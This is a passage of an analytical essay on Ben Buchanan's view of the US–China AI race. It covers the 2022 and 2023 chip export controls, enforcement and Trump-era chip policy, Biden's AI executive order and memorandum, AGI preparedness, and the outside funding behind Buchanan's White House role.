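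The study challenges the expectation that repression will stifle innovation. Perhaps it counts more against Voorhees, who is confident that Xi faces hurdles, than against Buchanan and Imbrie, who say only that democracies can win. Buchanan and Imbrie could reply that a new software product is not necessarily a breakthrough. The economists themselves describe most of what they counted as small inventions, and they do not claim that China's AI industry rests mainly on repression. Facial recognition also suits a police state unusually well, because the police are a large customer and hold the data that the software needs, whereas a language model depends much more on chips.

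Democracies have a similar cycle. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, whose military research helped produce the internet. Beraja told MIT News that the findings do not contradict the large body of research showing that democratic institutions produce more growth over time. But the findings show that an autocracy can tighten its control and improve its technology at the same time, so democracies cannot simply wait for it to fall behind.

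### The American lead in 2026

In late 2026 the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese and are some months behind. So an autocracy has not raced ahead, but the American lead is not very comfortable.

The gap in computing power is much larger. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around ten percent. He considers compute, rather than models, the most significant American advantage. The gap supports Buchanan's old conviction that compute is what matters, but its connection to democracy is less clear. Qi advises democracies to cripple their rivals by cutting off chips, and a country could succeed at that without being any freer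 or more inventive than its rival. Buchanan and Imbrie's best answer would be that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan make much of the chipmaking machinery, and that getting allies to cooperate is one of the things they said democracies could do.

Open research has been more awkward for them. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies give many of theirs away. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million, with over 180,000 models derived from them. Governments in poorer countries like open models because they are cheap and can run on local machines, which keeps the data in the country. In this respect China is more open than the United States, at least with its products, and Ringquist's remark about countries that have not chosen the American model looks well-founded.

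Buchanan has since told ChinaTalk that countries compete to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to use them in national security, and that compute helps most with building them. The lead in compute "buys us time", he said, but a country gets no credit for the lead if it wastes that time. His example was the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun Europe in the Second.

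He has also become less sure that the lead will last. In Foreign Affairs in late 2025, he and Tantum Collins, who had worked with him in the White House, warned that the limits of America's approach of leaving AI largely to private companies could "erode—and perhaps even end—U.S. dominance". Nuclear weapons, space travel and the internet, by contrast, grew out of government programmes or public money. In 2022 Buchanan and Imbrie considered the innovative ecosystem democracy's most important strength. Buchanan now thinks it needs a new bargain with the state to keep going.

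### Is democracy against autocracy the right contrast?

Some critics object to framing the contest as "democracy versus autocracy". In Nonzero's *Power in the Age of AI* (2023), the journalist Robert Wright discussed how useful that framework is with Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had just published a book on AI and power. Guéhenno (2022) had already rejected it in *Why Democracy vs. Autocracy Misses the Point*. He thought that data, the internet and AI were causing an upheaval of a kind seen once in hundreds of years, and that talk of a confrontation between two kinds of government distracted people from it.

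The National Endowment for Democracy's report gives a more practical reason for doubt. The worst uses of AI surveillance are in closed autocracies, but the risks exist under every type of government, and companies based in democracies also sell the tools. The report's particular concern is countries that mix democratic and autocratic practices, where new surveillance powers could help an illiberal government entrench itself. The idea of a contest between Washington and Beijing does little to explain such countries, which may buy cameras from both sides.

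A democracy could also win the race without most of its citizens benefiting. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026) argues that the clearest winners so far are a handful of large American companies, which profit from the race whoever is ahead. But democracies are using the remedies it mentions: antitrust law, human rights protections and public alternatives to corporate AI.

This last point suggests the best defence of Buchanan and Imbrie's contrast, which is that it depends less on whether governments are virtuous than on whether other people can correct them. Governments of every kind may want to watch their citizens, but citizens of a democracy have some means of stopping them. When the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, Anthropic could at least put its case to a judge. The National Endowment's report is compatible with this defence, since it calls for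 transparency and for civil society to take part in decisions, both of which are easier to get where officials face elections.

That defence does little about the danger of the race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach to China risks conflict and has impeded work on an international framework for safe AI. Scharre, too, has worried about a race to the bottom on safety. Buchanan and Imbrie would presumably answer that democracies should agree on norms among themselves first and then press others to accept them. But an accident with a Chinese system could also harm people in democracies, and norms that only democracies accept would not prevent it.

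## Buchanan in the White House: chip controls and military AI

Buchanan spent all four years of the Biden administration in the White House, where he could act on some of what he and Imbrie had written. He moved from the science office to the National Security Council as director for technology and national security, and was special adviser for AI from June 2023 to January 2025 (Legal Tech News, *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security*, 2025). He told ChinaTalk that he owed his promotions less to deep knowledge of AI than to his ability to explain it to people like the president. Imbrie, meanwhile, served at the State Department.

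### The case for controlling chips

In his 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Buchanan, then at CSET, argued that compute mattered more than data and explained why the United States could use compute against China. OpenAI estimated that the compute used by the leading AI projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. China imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the chips produced there. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking machines. A few friendly governments could therefore slow China down if they agreed to.

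Buchanan also saw that a ban on Western chips would free Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitors and might help them grow. He thought limiting exports of chipmaking machines could be the most promising approach, because China was less likely to develop those on its own.

Several people who shared Buchanan's view of compute joined the White House in 2021, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Chris McGuire. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical account, traces the chip controls to Chhabra, Buchanan and their colleague Jason Matheny. Buchanan gives much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, for listening to them when most of the government was busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine. The controls still took until late 2022. In one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were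 now putting it into practice.

### How the controls worked

The Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October 2022, and they covered chips, machines and people. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips, or parts for a supercomputer there. The requirement also applied to certain chips made abroad, which was essential because many of the leading chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.

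Exporters also needed a licence to supply any Chinese factory making chips above a certain level of sophistication. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 14- or 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Officials would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. Americans needed a licence to help such factories too, so an engineer could not get round the ban on machines by taking expertise to China.

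In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that China used these chips for weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. None of these uses depends on AGI, and Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls made sense whether or not anyone believed in it, because the same chips help to design nuclear weapons and break codes.

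Sullivan had described a broader aim three weeks earlier, saying that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Commerce officials repeated the phrase when briefing the public on the new rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). In *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen asked Buchanan whether he had also been thinking about more general AI systems. Allen noted that the law requires officials to give a justification, but not to list every reason they have. Buchanan said he had long believed such systems were important but would not speak for his colleagues. He said China's military use of American chips was beyond dispute, and "that's kind of all you need".

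This seems slightly hasty. The controls apply to every buyer in China, including companies that want chips to recommend films or sell shoes. Under China's policy of civil-military fusion, a chip in a private data centre may also be available to the military. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo cited the policy by name when she tightened the rules in 2023. The official case for such broad controls therefore depends partly on how closely Chinese technology firms work with the military, which Buchanan himself considers an open question. The argument based on frontier AI avoids this problem because it treats China's whole AI industry as the concern.

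Allen thought that allies might have been easier to persuade if the administration had made that second case openly. Buchanan doubted that allies looked to export regulations for a world view. He was proud that the Netherlands and Japan later adopted their own controls on chipmaking machines.

### The 2023 revision and Buchanan's regrets

Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the first version of the chip rule, in 2022, covered only chips that both calculated quickly and communicated quickly with one another. CSET explains that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, legally made versions of its chips for China that stayed under the communication limit. Officials concluded that these were nearly as good for training AI.

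A revision of the chip controls in October 2023 dropped the communication test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a chip now needed a licence if its total performance was above the old threshold or its "performance density" was above a new one. Density is a chip's performance relative to its size, and limiting it made it harder to get round the first limit by buying many small, efficient chips. Exporters also needed a licence to sell these chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its foreign subsidiaries, wherever the chips were going.

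Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his own view was "always maximalist". He would have used the density measure from the start and moved sooner on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data fast enough to keep it working. The administration restricted that memory only in December 2024, seven weeks before leaving office, in a rule Buchanan did not work on.

He also regrets how slowly the administration restricted exports of chipmaking machines. It could have applied American law to foreign-made machines, as it had with chips, but it negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese instead. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, mentioned a chart showing that equipment exports doubled after the controls began. So the policy was weakest in the area that Buchanan had called most promising in 2020. By his own account at CSIS, he had left that area to other experts. *The New Fire* counts cooperation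 with allies among the strengths of democracies, but here it delayed the controls, and Chinese factories could keep buying machines during the negotiations.

### Nvidia, DeepSeek and enforcement

Nvidia disliked the controls from the beginning. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), a *New York Times* interview, Buchanan answered that every advanced AI chip finds a buyer anyway and that Nvidia's share price had risen tenfold since October 2022. Klein asked him to address the strong version of the argument, that a company that cannot sell to China has a smaller market in the long run. Buchanan accepted this but thought national security was worth the cost. He might have had more trouble answering his own argument from 2020, that shutting out Western chips helps Chinese chipmakers grow, because Nvidia's high share price does not refute it.

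In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones and had apparently needed far less compute. Nvidia's shares fell, and many people concluded that chips mattered less than Buchanan thought, but he did not change his mind. The White House had been following DeepSeek since late 2023, and he recalled DeepSeek's chief executive saying that the main obstacle was getting advanced chips, not money or talent. The company had bought some chips legally and, it seems, smuggled others. Buchanan added that American companies were finding the same efficiencies and could apply them to more chips.

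In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind, which fits his view. But that is a fairly short lead for countries with roughly seven times as much compute.

Buchanan considers weak enforcement the best objection to the controls, and says nobody raised it with him at the time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which has to catch smugglers and front companies, is chronically short of money. At CSIS, Allen brought up press reports of large-scale smuggling and of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC making AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Buchanan quoted his Commerce colleagues' saying that "you don't dam half a river", and agreed that weak enforcement would threaten the logic of the whole policy, which is why he wants the bureau to be better funded.

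### Chip policy under Trump

In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued that January and which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. This rule was separate from the 2022 controls, and the licensing system for China stayed in place, but the new administration has been more willing to approve sales. In April 2025 it cut China off from some newer chips, then reversed that decision in July after heavy lobbying, according to *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025).

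By late 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 chip on a case-by-case basis. Nash (2026) mentions documents in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* showing that the administration had approved huge sales. Federal investigators were looking into whether other chips had reached China illegally, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

Congress has been moving the other way, and in July 2026 its members added the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren warned that company profits could override national security, but the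 act's main champion is a Republican, Jim Banks. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to keep the act and two related bills in the package. It was not yet law as of 4 December.

Buchanan had told ChinaTalk a year earlier that a bipartisan consensus was forming that even lobbying could not overcome. That looks right about Congress but wrong about the White House. Enforcement also remains a problem. On the day of that agreement, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how many of the company's chips had reached China. Buchanan's former colleague Chris McGuire still saw unanswered questions afterwards (McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

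### The executive order and the memorandum

Chip controls hold a rival back, but they do not make American AI safe or help the government use it. Buchanan worked on President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which addressed both safety and government use.

The executive order dealt with AI in health care, hiring, housing and public safety, mostly by giving federal agencies tasks and deadlines. Its one notable requirement for companies was that the leading developers, which had already promised to test their models for dangers, share the results with the government. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Buchanan says one chief executive estimated that complying took about one employee-day a year.

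His reason for requiring this was that some dangers affect everybody, but no company has enough incentive to deal with them. The usual example is an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon. The government had many biologists, while the AI companies had few. The administration also set up an AI Safety Institute, where government experts could examine new models before release if companies agreed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. In July 2024, officials reported that they did not yet have evidence to justify restricting open-weight models.

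The memorandum grew out of the order and covered defence and intelligence. Pentagon officials would tell Buchanan, correctly, that they had used AI for decades. They mostly meant systems built for one task, such as labelling pictures, whereas the new models could handle many. Because the Pentagon had not funded these models, it did not understand them as well as it had earlier technologies. Biden therefore directed the agencies to adopt them. Buchanan's example was satellite photography. The United States collects far more images than its analysts can look at, and software can search them and pass the important ones to a person.

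Buchanan said the memorandum also described at length what the government would not do with AI. Buchanan and Collins describe strict limits meant to prevent human rights abuses, domestic surveillance and other unethical uses, which they call essential for winning the trust of AI developers and the public. Using the best models available and stating the limits in advance is a fuller answer than Buchanan and Imbrie gave in 2022 to the question of how a democracy can arm itself with AI and keep its values. But a president had set these limits for his own officials, and another president could remove them.

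The administration also sought agreement abroad, as the book had recommended. By the end of 2024, 56 countries had signed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Allen contrasted this with a United Nations group on lethal autonomous weapons that had not even defined the term after ten years. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the declaration, since governments sign statements of good practice much more readily than bans.

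Trump repealed the executive order soon after taking office, and with it the duty to share test results. The Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Trump's AI plan gives it a prominent role. The memorandum was still in force in late 2025, though Buchanan and Collins complained that the administration had done little to carry it out and had dismissed some of the experts it depended on. A few months later, the Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Whatever the memorandum's status by then, it did not reassure Anthropic enough to give up its own restriction on domestic surveillance.

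### AGI without a plan

After leaving office, Buchanan began warning people about AI. He told Klein in March 2025 that he expected "extraordinarily capable" AI systems within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. He dislikes the term AGI, which he defined as a system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can. He was not sure anyone would build quite that by 2029, but he expected something close. He also spoke of huge risks and said, "I am not an AI evangelist," which sounds like an echo of the book.

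Klein agreed about the technology but worried that cutting off China's chips might make it compete harder. Buchanan knew this problem well, because his book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* is about how states mistake each other's defensive moves for threats. He replied that declining to sell a product is not a declaration of war, and that he had flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with Chinese officials. Klein thought the Chinese already understood exactly what the United States was doing.

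Klein's sharper complaint was that people kept telling him the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then gave vague answers when he asked what to do about it. He pressed Buchanan on whether anyone in the White House had written down options in case AI put large numbers of people out of work. Buchanan said that he and his colleagues had talked to economists but any serious response would need Congress, and he shared Klein's dissatisfaction with stock answers such as retraining. More generally, he thought it consistent to see a technology coming without having a "14-point plan" for 2027. The chip controls were an exception because they were a good idea in almost any future and gained time. After the interview, Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* discussed the same question of what taking AGI seriously would mean.

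Buchanan's humility about regulation is reasonable, since a rule written too early may fit the wrong technology. His humility about unemployment is less convincing, because a government can prepare options without committing to any. The lack of a plan is especially awkward because Buchanan sees no value in a lead that is wasted. By that standard, the chip controls are worth only as much as what the United States does with the extra time.

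Buchanan has given two accounts of how the lead in AI should be used. He told Klein that it should ideally be used for safety and coordination, perhaps even with China, and for "not rushing ahead". Of the three competitions he described to ChinaTalk, he was most worried about the one to put AI to use in national security. He wanted someone to do for AI what Admiral Hyman Rickover did for nuclear propulsion in the navy. He recalled that for most of his time in the White House, AI models were not available even on its unclassified computers. A government can pursue both aims, but it has the same few months for both, and it takes time to test a model carefully before soldiers rely on it and to redesign an army's work around it.

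His essay with Collins, published later that year, is the closest he has come to a plan. They propose that the government give AI companies what they cannot provide for themselves: enough electricity, visas for foreign researchers and protection from foreign spies. In return, the companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt AI. Anthropic estimated that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. On jobs, Buchanan and Collins say only that the government may have to pay for retraining or help restructure the economy, an answer that would probably not have satisfied Klein.

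### Outside money and Anthropic

Some critics object more to how Buchanan got his White House job than to his policies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, who had founded CSET, brought him into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This law lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

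CSET received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips. In 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz argued that large AI companies were using arrangements like this to shape policy from inside the government in order to hold back competitors.

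Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He noted that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. Buchanan argued for chip controls in print in the summer of 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so that investment cannot explain why he believed in them. The leading AI companies also did not get everything they wanted. Buchanan says they did not know that the duty to share test results was coming, and not all of them were pleased about it. A donor can still have great influence without changing anyone's mind, by funding the research of people who already agree, which makes them more likely to end up in government.

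Buchanan's links with Anthropic have since become direct. In a March 2025 interview, Klein introduced Buchanan as someone no AI lab was paying. By late 2025 Buchanan was advising Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, which he disclosed in *Foreign Affairs* and to ChinaTalk. Anthropic had also hired several former Biden officials, which annoyed people working on AI in the Trump administration, according to The Information.

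None of this shows that Buchanan is wrong about chips. But he told ChinaTalk that lobbying by companies with a stake in a decision is partly legitimate and can also corrode national security. He was talking about opponents of the controls, especially Nvidia. Anthropic also has a stake in the controls, since they keep chips from its Chinese competitors.
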